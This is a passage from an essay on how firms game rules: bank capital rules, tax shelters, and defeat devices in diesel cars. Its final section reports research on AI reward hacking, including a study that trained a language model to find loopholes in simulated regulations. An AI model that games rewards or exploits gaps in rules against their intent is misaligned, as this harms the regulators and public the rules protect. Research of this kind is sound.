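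The evidence suggests that banks set up conduits to save capital, rather than for other reasons such as serving customers. Banks with less capital relative to their total assets sponsored more conduits with liquidity guarantees. There was no such pattern for conduits with credit guarantees, which were nearly identical but saved no capital. Spain and Portugal required the same capital whether assets were in a conduit or on the balance sheet, and their banks sponsored no conduits. Two countries are a small sample, but they suggest that a full correction in 2004 would have worked.

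Regulators made a fuller correction after the crisis. In 2009 the Basel Committee raised the share of short guarantees that counted under its standard method to 50%, the same as for long ones, and in 2010 American regulators withdrew the 2004 exemption. The market for commercial paper issued by conduits has stayed far below its 2007 peak.

### Letting banks measure their own risk

Basel II, which European countries introduced from 2007, was meant to fix the crude weights of Basel I. Large banks could apply to calculate weights using their own models. A bank estimated the probability that each company would default within a year, and a formula turned this into a risk weight. Banks would need less capital for loans to safe borrowers and more for loans to risky ones, so they would have less reason to prefer risky borrowers.

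It also meant that banks reported the number that determined their own capital requirement. Supervisors had to approve each model, but many banks had more than 100 models with thousands of parameters.

Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, studied the 45 German banks that chose to use their own risk models. Supervisors approved the models one portfolio at a time, so for several years each bank had some loans under its own models and others under the old fixed weights. Banks estimated default probabilities for both groups, but the estimates affected capital requirements only for the first group.

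A company that borrowed from two of these banks might have one loan in each group. Its chance of default was the same for both loans, since defaulting on one generally counts as defaulting on all. Yet for the same company in the same year, banks' estimates of that chance were 22–29% lower when the estimate determined how much capital they had to hold.

The default estimates for loans under the models were also too low. From 2008 to 2012, the average estimate for these loans was 1.8%, but between 2.1% and 3.0% of them defaulted each year. For the other loans, the average estimate was 2.6%, and between 1.9% and 2.6% defaulted. The recession cannot easily explain the difference between the two groups, because it affected both and the difference lasted into the recovery.

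Banks also seem to have known which loans were riskier. They charged an average of 8.8% interest on loans covered by the models and 7.9% on the others, the opposite of what their default estimates would suggest. Behn and colleagues could infer interest rates from repayments for only a small part of the sample, but the difference also appeared when they compared loans to the same company.

Under the formula, banks gained most from underestimating the default risk of the safest companies, where a small cut in the estimate produced a large cut in required capital. Behn and colleagues divided the loans into four equal groups by reported risk and calculated how much capital banks would have needed if they had used actual default rates.

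| Loans by reported risk | Actual defaults as a multiple of the estimate | Capital for $100 million, using estimates | Capital for $100 million, using actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safest quarter | about 9 | $1.9 million | $6.1 million |
| Second quarter | 4.5 | $3.9 million | $7.8 million |
| Third quarter | 2.7 | $6.7 million | $9.4 million |
| Riskiest quarter | 1.2 | $13.5 million | $14.3 million |

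These figures are for loans without collateral. Across the 45 banks, the shortfall was €34.7 billion, or 76% of the capital they were required to hold for such loans.

Behn and colleagues found the largest errors in loans made after the reform. They did not find that banks lowered their estimates for existing loans once a model was approved. They suspect that loan officers stopped recording bad news that would not otherwise reach the model, such as doubts about a company's managers. If so, a supervisor could have checked every equation and found nothing wrong. The models were slightly better than the others at ranking borrowers by risk, though their estimates were too low overall.

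### A simple ratio and a floor

The Basel Committee agreed on the first parts of Basel III in 2010 and the last in 2017. Basel III still let banks use their own models but added two limits that depend less on them.

One is a leverage ratio. A bank must have core capital of at least 3% of its total exposure, which is mostly its assets, whatever their risk weights. For $100 million of loans, it needs at least $3 million of core capital, even if it models them as almost riskless.

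The other is an output floor, which prevents a bank's total risk-weighted assets from falling below 72.5% of what they would be under standard weights. For a bank that held only unrated corporate loans with a standard weight of 100%, the minimum capital would be $5.8 million per $100 million of loans, close to the $6.1 million that actual defaults implied for the safest German loans. But the floor applies to the whole bank, so a bank could still underestimate the risk of some loans if its estimates for others were high enough.

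Basel III also raised the minimum default probability a bank may use for a company from 0.03% to 0.05%. This would have made little difference in Germany, where banks reported an average default probability of 0.06% for the safest quarter of loans, but 0.53% of those loans defaulted.

Andrew Haldane and Vasileios Madouros, both then at the Bank of England, argued for going much further in *The Dog and the Frisbee* (2012). A dog can catch a frisbee by following a simple rule about its angle of sight, without solving equations of motion. Basel I took up 30 pages and Basel III more than 600. Haldane and Madouros argued that a formula with thousands of parameters, estimated from a few decades of data, will fit chance patterns in that data and miss the next crisis. Among about 100 large banks, the simple ratio of capital to assets before the crisis predicted failure better than the risk-weighted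 ratio.

Some of that advantage may disappear once regulators rely on the simple ratio. Acharya and colleagues used it to measure how short of capital a bank was, partly because most banks were not trying to meet a target for it. When American banks had to meet such a target, they sold notes worth 0.1% of a conduit to move the rest off their books.

A leverage ratio also recreates the problem that risk weights were supposed to solve. A bank that needs $3 million of capital for any $100 million of assets has a reason to replace government bonds with riskier assets. American regulators recently loosened the ratio for the largest banks because they thought it discouraged those banks from holding government debt. Michelle Bowman, who heads bank supervision at the Federal Reserve, said in October that banks were using the extra room to buy more government debt, according to *Bowman says eSLR reform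 has boosted bond market function* (2026) in American Banker.

Using both rules makes each harder to game, since a bank that buys risky assets to exploit the leverage ratio will need more capital under the risk weights. Haldane and Madouros would have accepted a less precise measure of risk if outsiders could check it. The German evidence supports them, because much of the models' extra precision was in numbers the banks had understated.

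### The last day of the quarter

In many countries, banks calculate some or all of their leverage ratio from their balance sheet on the last day of each quarter, which gives them a reason to shrink the balance sheet for that day.

The easiest business to shrink is repo, in which a bank borrows cash overnight against bonds. Benjamin Munyan reported in *Regulatory Arbitrage in Repo Markets* (2015) that banks from outside the United States withdrew an average of $170 billion from one large American repo market at the end of each quarter, about a tenth of the market. The borrowing resumed soon afterwards. American banks have less reason to withdraw at quarter-end because their regulators use averages over the quarter.

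Zou found the same weakness in American air monitors that ran on published dates, but it should be easier to fix in banks. Banks know their balance sheets every day, so daily averages need no new instruments. In 2019 the Basel Committee told banks to publish average figures for repo and similar lending alongside the quarter-end ones, but in most countries compliance with the minimum can still depend on the quarter-end figure. The practice does not prove that banks are unsafe during the rest of the quarter, but it makes their reported ratios a poor guide to how much they have borrowed in that time.

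### Where Basel III stands in late 2026

The EU has applied most of the final Basel III rules since January 2025, but postponed those for banks' trading to January 2027. Its output floor is 55% this year and will reach 72.5% in 2030. Until the end of 2032, banks calculating the floor may give loans to an unrated company a weight of 65% instead of the standard 100% if their own model estimates its chance of default at 0.5% or less. With the floor at 72.5%, this lowers the minimum capital for the loan book of safe companies from $5.8 million to about $3.8 million. The limit on banks' models therefore still depends partly on the models' own estimates.

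Britain will introduce most of the rules on January 1, 2027, and phase in its floor by 2030.

The United States has not finished revising its rules. In March its three main bank regulators withdrew a 2023 plan and issued new proposals (R Street Institute, *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update*, 2026). The new version would lower requirements for large banks by about 5%, while an earlier version might have raised them by 20%, according to the Chinese financial news site CFi.CN (2026). Bautzer and Wilkes noted that the new proposal gave banks no deadline (*One thing missing from US Basel III proposal*, 2026). On December 1 Bowman told Congress that she expected the Federal Reserve to approve the final rules this month (Schroeder, *Fed set to finalize 'Basel' bank capital rules by end of year*, 2026). Since 2010, American law has stopped large banks from using their own models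 to go below the standard requirement, so the United States already had a stricter floor than Basel III's.

Banks began using their own models in 2007, and the EU's limit on them will not fully apply until 2033. Kane's prediction that regulators would move more slowly than banks looks right here, although much of the delay came from lobbying and political disagreement rather than from misunderstanding the problem.

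### Would faster revision help?

A regulator that revised its rules quickly might still fail to stop firms from gaming them if the firms learned each new version just as quickly. Xufeng He (2026) tested this in *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules*, using a computer simulation with only synthetic data. The firms are simple programs whose costs, profits and options the researcher chose, so the results cannot show how real banks or other companies behave.

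Each simulated market had 80 firms, which chose among seven strategies ranging from doing more than the law required to openly breaking it. They learned by trial and error and copied profitable competitors. The simulation measured how many firms ended up just inside the legal limit and how much harm all the firms did to consumers.

| Type of regulation | Share of firms just inside the limit | Harm to consumers (index) |
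|---|---|---|
| Vague rule, never revised | 36.7% | 0.175 |
| Precise rule, never revised | 41.1% | 0.202 |
| Precise rule with ordinary updates | 40.9% | 0.194 |
| Precise rule with updates, outcome checks and randomized audits | 38.0% | 0.177 |

Ordinary updates changed the limit and the number of audits when harm or clustering rose. They reduced harm slightly, but their effect on clustering was too small to distinguish from chance. Firms mostly moved to the new limit. The last type of regulation did better with the same expected number of audits. It let the regulator intervene when a firm seemed to be causing harm, even if the firm was within the limit, and made it harder to predict which firms near the limit it would audit.

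The outcome checks mattered more than the randomness. Removing them raised harm from 0.177 to 0.197, while removing the randomness raised it only to 0.179. Even with both, about 80% of firms chose a strategy that exploited or broke the limit. The reduction in clustering disappeared when the simulation used a wider definition of "just inside".

The model assumes that the regulator gets a noisy, delayed signal of harm while there is still time to act. Bank supervisors can get such a signal before a bank fails by comparing its estimates of borrower defaults with actual defaults every year. German banks had to review their models annually and correct them if the estimates did not fit. The underestimates persisted throughout the five years that Behn and colleagues studied, so requiring this check was not enough to correct them.

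### Stronger banks and lending outside them

One reading of this history is that banks will always find another way around the rules. They first lent to riskier borrowers, then used conduits, and later relied on optimistic models and shrank their balance sheets at quarter-end. The other reading is that regulators have made slow progress, because each problem was smaller or easier to see than the one before.

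Banks have much more capital than they used to. Among the large international banks that the Basel Committee monitors, the best-quality capital rose from about 7% of risk-weighted assets in 2011 to about 13% in the early 2020s. Banks could have produced some of this increase by lowering their risk weights, but core capital also rose from about 3.5% to 6% of total exposure, which does not depend on the weights. No large international bank failed in the 2020 pandemic, though governments helped by supporting the people and companies that owed banks money.

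The bank failures of 2023 are a warning against relying on either ratio. Silicon Valley Bank had put much of its money into government-backed bonds, which had low risk weights because their issuers were very unlikely to default. When interest rates rose, the bonds it planned to hold to maturity lost about $15 billion in market value, nearly as much as all its capital. Neither ratio reflected the loss, because both used the bonds' book value. The capital rules left out an important risk, though Silicon Valley Bank does not seem to have been gaming them as banks had with conduits. Credit Suisse reported capital of about 14% of risk-weighted assets a few months before it had to be rescued because customers had lost confidence and withdrawn their money.

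Some lending has also moved to firms that do not take deposits and are not bound by the Basel rules. Buchak and colleagues estimated in *Fintech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and the Rise of Shadow Banks* (2018) that such lenders nearly doubled their share of new American mortgages between 2007 and 2015, and that heavier regulation of banks explained about 60% of the growth. Wiener (2026), in *New Basel endgame rules will make banks competitive in mortgages again*, expects the American proposal to draw banks back into the mortgage market. If regulators do this by lowering requirements, some lending will return to banks, but regulators will give up some of the protection those requirements provide.

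Corporate loans have moved too, often to private credit funds that borrow from banks. Suppose a fund buys the $100 million loan book with $50 million from its investors and $50 million from a bank. If the bank arranges its loan as a senior claim on the pool, American rules can give the loan a risk weight of 20%, and the bank needs only $0.8 million of capital.

This is exactly what a bank needed for a conduit after 2004, but the risk is divided differently. The fund's investors would lose their entire $50 million before the bank lost anything, whereas conduit investors lost almost nothing and the banks bore nearly all the losses. On this evidence, the revisions have done more than move the gap, because much of the risk has moved with the loans.

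How much protection this gives depends on what happens when many funds are in trouble at once. American banks have lent more than $1 trillion to non-bank financial firms, many of which can also draw on credit lines at short notice. Conduits also looked safe on past data. Banks discovered how much they had promised only when investors everywhere stopped renewing the conduits' paper in the same month.

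## Whether judging by purpose stops avoidance: tax law and the defeat-device ban

American regulators had to rewrite their capital rules before they could act against conduits. But a judge who enforces a rule by its purpose can reject a scheme that nobody foresaw, even if it fits the text. Tax courts have argued for about ninety years over whether they should do this, and two early cases had opposite outcomes.

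In 1928 Evelyn Gregory owned an American company that held shares in another. She wanted to sell the shares, but taking the proceeds from her company as a dividend would have meant a large tax bill. The tax code let owners move assets between companies tax-free in a "reorganization". She set up a new company, had the old one transfer the shares to it, and closed it six days after creating it, which passed the shares to her. She sold them for $133,333 and declared a capital gain, which was taxed at a lower rate. In *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935), the Supreme Court accepted that people may arrange their affairs to pay less tax. But it held that her transfer was not what Congress had meant by a reorganization, because the new company had never done any business.

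The Duke of Westminster did better in Britain. For one of his taxes, he could deduct annual payments promised in a deed, but not his servants' wages. He signed deeds promising his gardener and other staff a regular sum for seven years, whether or not they worked for him. The understanding was that they would keep working and not claim their full wages as well. The tax authority argued that these payments were really wages. In 1935 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, decided for the Duke by four votes to one. The majority based his tax on the legal rights the deeds created, not on the substance of the arrangement.

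British courts moved away from this position in 1981, in a case about a farming company called Ramsay. The company had tried to use a ready-made scheme that produced a loss for tax purposes but no real loss. The House of Lords held that judges could look at such a scheme as a whole and ask what Parliament had meant to tax.

### A $98 million loss that cost $6 million

In 1988 the toothpaste maker Colgate-Palmolive made a capital gain of $104.7 million, mostly by selling a subsidiary, according to the Department of Justice's Supreme Court brief in *ACM Partnership v. CIR*. The next spring the investment bank Merrill Lynch offered the company a way to create a loss to offset the gain.

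The scheme used a rule for installment sales in which the total price depends on future events. Because the seller cannot yet calculate the profit, the rule spread the cost of the asset evenly over the years in which payments could arrive. This works well if the payments are also fairly even, but Merrill Lynch arranged for 80% of the price to arrive in the first year.

In October 1989 Colgate, Merrill Lynch and an affiliate of a Dutch bank formed a partnership and contributed a total of $205 million to it. The Dutch affiliate, which owed no American tax, put in 83% of the money and Colgate 17%. In early November the partnership bought notes from Citicorp. It sold $175 million of them 24 days later for $140 million in cash and new notes worth roughly $35 million. The payments on the new notes would rise and fall with interest rates for five years, so the total price was uncertain.

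The payments were spread over six tax years, so the partnership subtracted only a sixth of its cost, about $29 million, from the $140 million it received in the first year. It reported a gain of $111 million, although it had sold the notes for about what they were worth. Most of this gain went to the Dutch affiliate. The other five-sixths of the cost, $146 million, now counted as the cost of the new notes, so anyone who sold them would report a large loss. Colgate and the partnership bought out the Dutch affiliate before the partnership sold the last of the new notes.

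| Tax gain or loss, in millions of dollars | Total | Dutch affiliate | Colgate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1989: partnership sells the Citicorp notes | +110.7 | +91.5 | +18.9 |
| 1989: Colgate's subsidiary sells some of the new notes | −32.4 | 0 | −32.4 |
| 1991: partnership sells the rest | −85.0 | 0 | −84.5 |
| Sum | −6.7 | +91.5 | −98.1 |

Merrill Lynch's small share makes up the difference. The gains and losses almost cancel, leaving a total close to the transaction's real cost of a little under $6 million. Colgate claimed a loss of $98 million because the untaxed partner had taken most of the gain. At the 34% rate then in force, that loss would have saved Colgate about $33 million.

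Colgate's head of tax worried from the start that the plan had no business purpose (Greenberg and McKee 1998, *ACM Partnership v. Comm*). In July an assistant treasurer wrote in his notes of a discussion with Merrill Lynch, "Every single step to be substantiated." Merrill Lynch then revised its proposal so the partnership would also buy back some of Colgate's debt. Colgate had real reasons to want this, but it could have bought back the debt without trading the Citicorp notes.

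The Tax Court ruled against the partnership in 1997. Over 24 days, the Citicorp notes had earned $3,500 more than a bank deposit would have. Colgate's share was $600, but the transaction had cost Colgate millions. An appeals court agreed in 1998 and let Colgate deduct only the $6 million or so it had actually lost. The dissenting judge suspected that his colleagues had applied a "smell test".

Merrill Lynch had formed 11 of these partnerships in about a year, according to the Tax Court opinion published by Tax Notes, so the government had more than one company to pursue. This illustrates Weisbach's point about how planners make rare transactions common.

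Despite defeats like this, accounting firms went on selling new tax shelters to rich individuals into the early 2000s. In 2005 KPMG admitted that it had sold fraudulent shelters, which had helped clients avoid $2.5 billion in tax, and agreed to pay $456 million.

### Writing the doctrine into law

A shelter can be worth trying even if a court would probably reject it. Suppose a company can spend $6 million on Colgate's scheme to save $33 million, and will owe only the ordinary tax if it loses. Ignoring interest, the scheme saves money on average if its chance of success, including the chance that no one audits it, is above about 18%.

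In 2010 Congress wrote the courts' approach into the tax code as the "economic substance" test and added a penalty. Where the test applies, a transaction must meaningfully change the taxpayer's economic position apart from tax, and the taxpayer must have a substantial purpose other than saving tax. Courts had disagreed about whether meeting one of these requirements was enough. A taxpayer who fails the test now owes an extra 20% of the unpaid tax, or 40% if they didn't disclose the transaction. In the example, a 40% penalty would add about $13 million to the cost of losing, so the scheme would be profitable on average only if its chance of success were above about 41%.

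Congress did not say clearly when the test applies, which matters because ordinary taxpayers often make choices only to save tax. In April 2026 an appeals court considered the question in a case about the telecommunications group Liberty Global. The 2017 tax reform introduced a deduction for certain foreign dividends and a new tax on foreign profits, but for some companies the deduction took effect first. Liberty Global used this gap in a four-step transaction called "Project Soy" and claimed a $2.4 billion deduction.

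The Treasury had tried to close the gap with a specific, retroactive regulation. A district court struck that regulation down because the Treasury had not consulted the public first, but then ruled against Liberty Global anyway under the general economic substance test.

According to the law firm Davis Polk's account of the appeal, Liberty Global had conceded that three of the four steps had no substantial purpose except tax, and argued that the test was not relevant to basic business choices such as when to sell a subsidiary. Two of the three judges rejected this argument because they saw the steps together as an elaborate way to get a benefit Congress had not intended. Proskauer, another law firm, reports that the court also imposed the 40% penalty.

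The dissenting judge thought the test should apply only when a tax provision depends on economic reality and the parties dispute whether the taxpayer really did what it requires. Congress deliberately made some provisions depend only on form. For example, an American can choose one type of retirement account over another purely to pay less tax, and Congress created the accounts to allow this. On this view, judges who disallow such choices are correcting Congress's drafting instead of enforcing its purpose.

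The Tax Court had unanimously held in November 2025 that judges must first decide whether the test is relevant. The Tenth Circuit, the appeals court in the Liberty Global case, did not say how to decide this. A company's position may therefore depend on where in the country it is. Crowell & Moring, which also advises taxpayers, complains that tax examiners began to raise the doctrine more often without clear guidance on when it applied.

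Davis Polk advises companies to document their non-tax reasons for a transaction at the time they make it. A company using a tax shelter can do this too, as Ann could with her shed. Colgate's staff tried the same approach in 1989, and it failed mainly because the numbers were so lopsided.

### Britain's double reasonableness test

British lawmakers worried more about catching honest taxpayers. The general anti-abuse rule that Parliament passed in 2013 applies to an arrangement when saving tax is one of its main purposes and it is abusive, meaning that nobody could reasonably regard it as a reasonable course of action under the tax provisions involved. Lawyers call this "double reasonableness" because a judge who finds a scheme unreasonable must also ask whether a reasonable person could disagree.

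Under this rule, Ann would almost certainly fail to avoid tax on her office building by buying a shed. The two families who swapped homes would be safe. The chain of exchanges between buildings, each worth 80% of the last, is a harder case. It would stand if some well-informed tax lawyers honestly thought it acceptable, even if the judge disagreed. The rule therefore allows some clever schemes in return for more certainty.

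HMRC has the burden of proof and must ask a panel of independent experts for an opinion before applying the rule. In its first opinion, in 2017, the panel considered a company that had rewarded employees with gold bullion to avoid income tax and national insurance, much as the financial firms had once used fine wine. It found the arrangement unreasonable. Since 2016, a taxpayer who loses under the rule can face a penalty of 60% of the tax.

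HMRC estimates that avoidance now makes up only about 1% of Britain's unpaid tax, but the general rule is not the only reason. Promoters have had to report many schemes to HMRC since 2004. Since 2014 HMRC has also been able to demand the disputed tax before a court decides, so users of schemes can no longer profit from delay alone. Nobody has a good way to count the schemes that these rules stopped advisers from selling. HMRC's figure also leaves out profit shifting that existing British law cannot prevent, which may involve more money than the avoidance it counts.

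### Moving profits by setting a price

Suppose a company sells €100 million of software in France and has costs of €60 million. At a tax rate of 25%, it owes €10 million on its €40 million profit. If a subsidiary in a country without corporate tax owns the patents, the French company can pay that subsidiary a royalty of €35 million. Its French profit then falls to €5 million and its tax to €1.25 million.

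The group can do much the same with loans, management fees or goods that one subsidiary sells to another. In most countries it must use an "arm's length" price, the price two unrelated companies would have agreed. This is an open standard, so a group cannot defeat it just by finding a gap in a definition. But unrelated companies rarely sell each other rights to a unique patent, so there may be no market price to compare with the €35 million. The group also knows much more about the patent than the tax authority.

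*The Missing Profits of Nations*, by the economists Thomas Tørsløv, Ludvig Wier and Gabriel Zucman, estimates that multinationals shifted 36% of the profits they made outside their home countries to tax havens this way in 2015, or more than $600 billion. The economists compared profits with wages, because it is much easier to move a patent on paper than a few thousand workers. In Ireland, foreign-owned companies reported about eight dollars of profit for every dollar of wages, far more than local companies did. The estimate depends on treating unusually high profits as shifted, although some of these companies do use more machinery or research than local ones. Other economists have argued that the underlying data count some American profits twice.

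The European Commission took the unusual route of challenging one of the largest arrangements under state aid law, which restricts government favors to one company that distort competition. Irish rulings in 1991 and 2007 had let two Apple subsidiaries assign most of their profits, almost untaxed, to "head offices" with no staff or premises. In 2016 the Commission decided that this was illegal aid and ordered Ireland to collect €13 billion plus interest from Apple. Ireland and Apple both contested the decision. A lower EU court annulled it in 2020, but the Court of Justice restored it in September 2024 because the Irish branches, not the head offices, had managed the business.

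In Apple's case the court could see that nobody at the head offices was doing anything. The Commission lost similar cases about Starbucks, Fiat and Amazon, where the parties argued more about the correct method for setting a price.

### A minimum tax on the result

Governments have since tried a method that depends less on the right royalty. In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed that large multinationals should pay at least 15% on their profits in each country where they operate. If a group pays less, a government collects a top-up tax, which is roughly

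top-up = (15% − the rate the group pays there) × its profit there

with an allowance for wages and physical assets. In the software example, the subsidiary has no staff and pays nothing, so the top-up is €5.25 million.

| | Tax in France | Tax on the royalty | Total tax | Saving from the royalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No royalty | €10 million | – | €10 million | – |
| Royalty, no minimum tax | €1.25 million | 0 | €1.25 million | €8.75 million |
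| Royalty with 15% minimum | €1.25 million | €5.25 million | €6.5 million | €3.5 million |

Nobody has to decide whether €35 million was a fair price or what the group meant to achieve. The group still gains by shifting profit, but 60% less than before. The country where the profit ends up may collect the top-up first. If it does not, the parent company's country can, or, failing that, other countries where the group operates. A haven that keeps its tax rate at zero lets another government collect the money. Bermuda, long a tax haven, introduced a 15% corporate tax in 2025.

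The minimum tax also has gaps. Governments can charge 15% and return some of the money through certain tax credits or subsidies, which the formula treats more favorably than a lower rate. The largest gap came from a political agreement on January 5, 2026, when the countries behind the tax adopted a "side-by-side" arrangement that excludes groups with an American parent from the second and third ways of collecting the top-up. Mayer Brown (2026) explains that these groups were excluded because American law was considered to tax their profits adequately already. RSM, an accounting network, notes that the United States was the only country to qualify at that date.

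The exemption applies to financial years starting in 2026 or later, and each country has to adopt it. An American group with the same €35 million royalty would still owe €5.25 million if the haven has its own minimum tax. If the haven has none, no other foreign government can collect that amount. The American minimum tax would still apply, but it is based on a group's average rate across foreign countries. A group that pays 25% on half its foreign profit and nothing on the other half averages 12.5%, and may owe the United States little more.

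Milin and Georges, in *The OECD's "Side-by-Side" System Preserves, But Weakens, the Global Minimum Tax*, call the arrangement flawed but better than abandoning the tax. That seems fair, since the first way of collecting the tax survives and gives havens a reason to keep their own 15% taxes. But although the formula was hard for companies to dispute, it has not protected the tax from a large government's objections.

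### Two readings of "defeat device"

The EU's ban on defeat devices has caused a similar dispute about purpose, with two courts reading the same sentence differently. A 2007 regulation defines a defeat device as a part of the car's design that senses something, such as temperature or speed, for the purpose of changing how the emission controls work, and that makes those controls less effective in conditions drivers can reasonably expect in normal use. The ban has exceptions for protecting the engine and for safety.

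Any reading of the defeat-device ban covers Volkswagen's original software, which recognized the laboratory test. The harder cases involve software such as a "temperature window", which fully recirculates exhaust gas only in certain weather. One Volkswagen engine did so only between 15°C and 33°C and below 1,000 meters. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that its software was a defeat device, because Europeans often drive in colder weather and at higher altitudes.

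The court interprets the ban mainly by looking at a device's effect on emissions. Lawmakers wanted cars to emit less NOx in real use, it reasons, so a device that weakens the controls in normal driving defeats that aim, whether or not it detects emissions tests. In another Volkswagen case, it held that even a 15% cut in exhaust recirculation in cold weather was enough for the ban to apply. It also reads the exceptions strictly. A carmaker must show that the device prevents an immediate risk to the engine that would make the car dangerous to drive, and that no other technology could prevent that risk. Saving money or keeping the engine cleaner does not justify a device. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *A vehicle manufacturer cannot be exempted from its liability* (2025) confirms that official approval is not an excuse either.

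British courts do not have to follow EU rulings made after the end of 2020, and in July 2026 the English High Court took a narrower view in a case brought by about 1.6 million car owners. Cockerill (2026), in *Various Claimants v Mercedes-Benz Group AG and Others*, held that a defeat device must sense some feature of the test and have the purpose of making the emission controls work better in response. A judge decides this purpose objectively, from how the device operates. Proving that the controls work less well on the road is not enough.

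Her first reason was the wording. A device must sense something "for the purpose of" making the controls behave differently, and she thought this could only sensibly mean differently from how they behave in the test. Some translations support her reading, since the Danish, Dutch and Romanian texts use the term "manipulation" device.

She also thought the lawmakers had more than one purpose. They mainly wanted cleaner air, but they also wanted carmakers to be able to plan and diesels to stay affordable. They expected to tighten the limits in stages and improve the tests later. She reasoned that it would be odd if the early rules had demanded more than the later ones. Both sides agreed that these cars did not have to meet the laboratory limits on the road.

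Cockerill found the broad reading hard to apply as well. All diesels must reduce exhaust recirculation when it is very hot or cold, or the fuel will not burn properly. A court would therefore have to decide which temperatures are normal. The owners proposed a range from −15°C, a winter temperature in Lapland, to 40°C. By their argument, software that briefly reduced recirculation by a fraction of a percentage point at −10°C would be illegal, which might make almost every diesel of the period illegal. At the other extreme, some carmakers' arguments would have let them do nearly anything as long as the car passed the test.

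Climate experts mapped where Europeans live and when they drive, and agreed that they lacked the data to define "normal" conclusively. Cockerill said that if she had to choose, she would define it as 3°C to 30°C and altitudes up to about 600 meters. Her choice is debatable because, by the evidence she cites, more than 85% of people in the EU experience 3°C or below at some point on more than 35 days a year, though often at night.

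### What the difference means for carmakers

The trial covered 20 sample cars and about 40 alleged devices. Three of the cars, one Mercedes and two Peugeot-Citroëns, had prohibited devices, according to Leigh Day (2026), a law firm for the owners. Mercedes had already removed its device in a 2015 update. According to the High Court of Justice's *Pan-NOx Diesel Emissions Group Litigation* (2026), most of the allegations would still have failed on a broader reading of the ban, but every lead manufacturer would have had at least one illegal device. Leigh Day says most of the sample cars would have had one.

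Suppose a carmaker gradually reduces exhaust recirculation below 10°C to limit wear on the engine. This is probably illegal in the EU, because Europeans often drive in such weather and ordinary wear is not an immediate danger. It is probably legal in England unless the owners can show that the software was designed around the test. Engineers usually tune a car for the test conditions first and then for other conditions, so it can perform best in the laboratory without any software that detects the test.

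The two readings agree more often than this suggests. Cockerill thought nearly all the devices in the EU cases would also have met her definition, since Volkswagen's temperature and altitude limits together nearly described laboratory conditions. Her definition includes the boundary of the test, so it might well cover the Fiat timer, which ran a few minutes longer than a standard test.

She was also less worried about a narrow ban because lawmakers had always planned better tests. Later events support her on this point. The road test made cars much cleaner after 2017 without anyone having to prove what their software was for. But it did nothing for the older cars in the case, for which the ban was the only protection outside the laboratory.

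In October the High Court refused the owners permission to appeal, so they must ask the Court of Appeal directly (Claims Journal, *UK Court Refuses Permission to Appeal in Diesel Emissions Suits Against Carmakers*, 2026). The EU's interpretation also leaves questions open. In November 2025 an Austrian court asked the Court of Justice whether judges should assess each device separately or the emission controls as a whole (Official Journal of the European Union, *Request for a preliminary ruling from the Landesgericht Steyr (Austria)*, 2026). The answer matters because a modern diesel may recirculate less exhaust but clean it more thoroughly afterwards.

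### When purpose held, and how long it took

Judges enforced a rule's purpose most easily when they could compare the form of a transaction with facts outside it. For example, Colgate claimed a loss of $98 million but had lost $6 million, Gregory's company lasted six days and did nothing, and Apple's head offices were empty. Courts had more trouble when they had no such comparison, as with the right price for a unique patent or the normal temperature for driving in Europe. They also disagreed when lawmakers had several aims, or when a tax provision concerned only form.

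Even the clear cases took years.

| Case | When the conduct took place | Court ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Gregory | 1928 | 1935 |
| Colgate | 1989–1991 | 1998 |
| Liberty Global | 2018 | 2026 |
| Apple and Ireland | 2003–2014 | 2024 |
| English diesel cars | made 2012–2017 | 2026, with an appeal possible |

Some of this delay arises because complicated schemes take time to understand. In the diesel case, the experts' reports alone came to more than 10,000 pages. Specific rules are not always faster, since regulators needed at least five years to deal properly with conduits. But companies can read a new rule, whereas after the Liberty Global ruling their lawyers still could not tell them exactly when the economic substance test applies.

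A long wait does less harm in tax than in most areas. If a government wins after ten years, it can collect the money with interest, and a large enough penalty can make up for the schemes it missed. A court can make a carmaker compensate the owners of a 2012 car, but it can't take back the NOx the car has emitted since.

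## What AI systems do when rewarded under written rules

Researchers have given AI systems written rules and a reward for doing well under them, which puts the systems in the same position as the bankers who designed Colgate's tax loss and the engineers who wrote Volkswagen's software.

Most of these systems are large language models, which write text and can often operate a computer. Developers improve them partly through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way the developers did not intend.

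Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, asked whether this kind of training would also lead a model to find loopholes in laws. They built SocioHack, a set of 72 simulated rule systems. They based 32 on real regulations with known loopholes, such as American rules on insider trading, drug patents and bankruptcy. They removed the authorities' later fixes from these and kept them as an answer key. Another 20 systems contained planted loopholes, and the last 20 moved the same loopholes to invented worlds, such as a magical academy, so that a model could not recognize a real institution.

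### Six plans a round

The model being trained was Qwen3-30B, a fairly small model that anyone can download. It received the rules, a role to play and a list of points for different outcomes. On a simulated social media platform, for example, it might gain a point for every 1,000 views and lose 100 points if the platform suspended its account. It was instructed to score highly, with no mention of loopholes. It then wrote six plans in ordinary language.

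A second model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, stood in for society. It matched each plan to a list of possible actions, worked out the consequences from a fixed description of how the system behaved, and added up the points. Qwen never received the list or the description.

A plan that broke a rule earned no reward. Any other plan earned between 0 and 1 for its rank among the six. It also earned 1 if it beat the best score so far, or 0.5 if it did not.

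| Plan | Score | For rank | For beating 70 or not | Reward | Compared with the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 1 | 1 | 2 | +1 |
| B | 80 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.75 | +0.75 |
| C | 60 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 40 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| E | 20 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| F | Breaks a rule | – | – | 0 | −1 |

The training made plans like A and B more likely and plans like D, E and F less likely. Gemini then wrote a new rule against each loophole that had worked and added it to the list for the next round. Gemini therefore closed every loophole as soon as Qwen used it, which bank regulators have never managed to do with banks. After ten rounds, Qwen had written 60 plans for each system.

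### What the training added

These plans covered 61% of the historical fixes, as judged by an AI that checked whether a plan exploited the gap a fix was meant to close. In the drug patent system, the loopholes appeared in roughly the order Americans had dealt with them. The first matched a 2003 law and the next a 2013 Supreme Court decision. Later ones matched bills that Congress has not passed.

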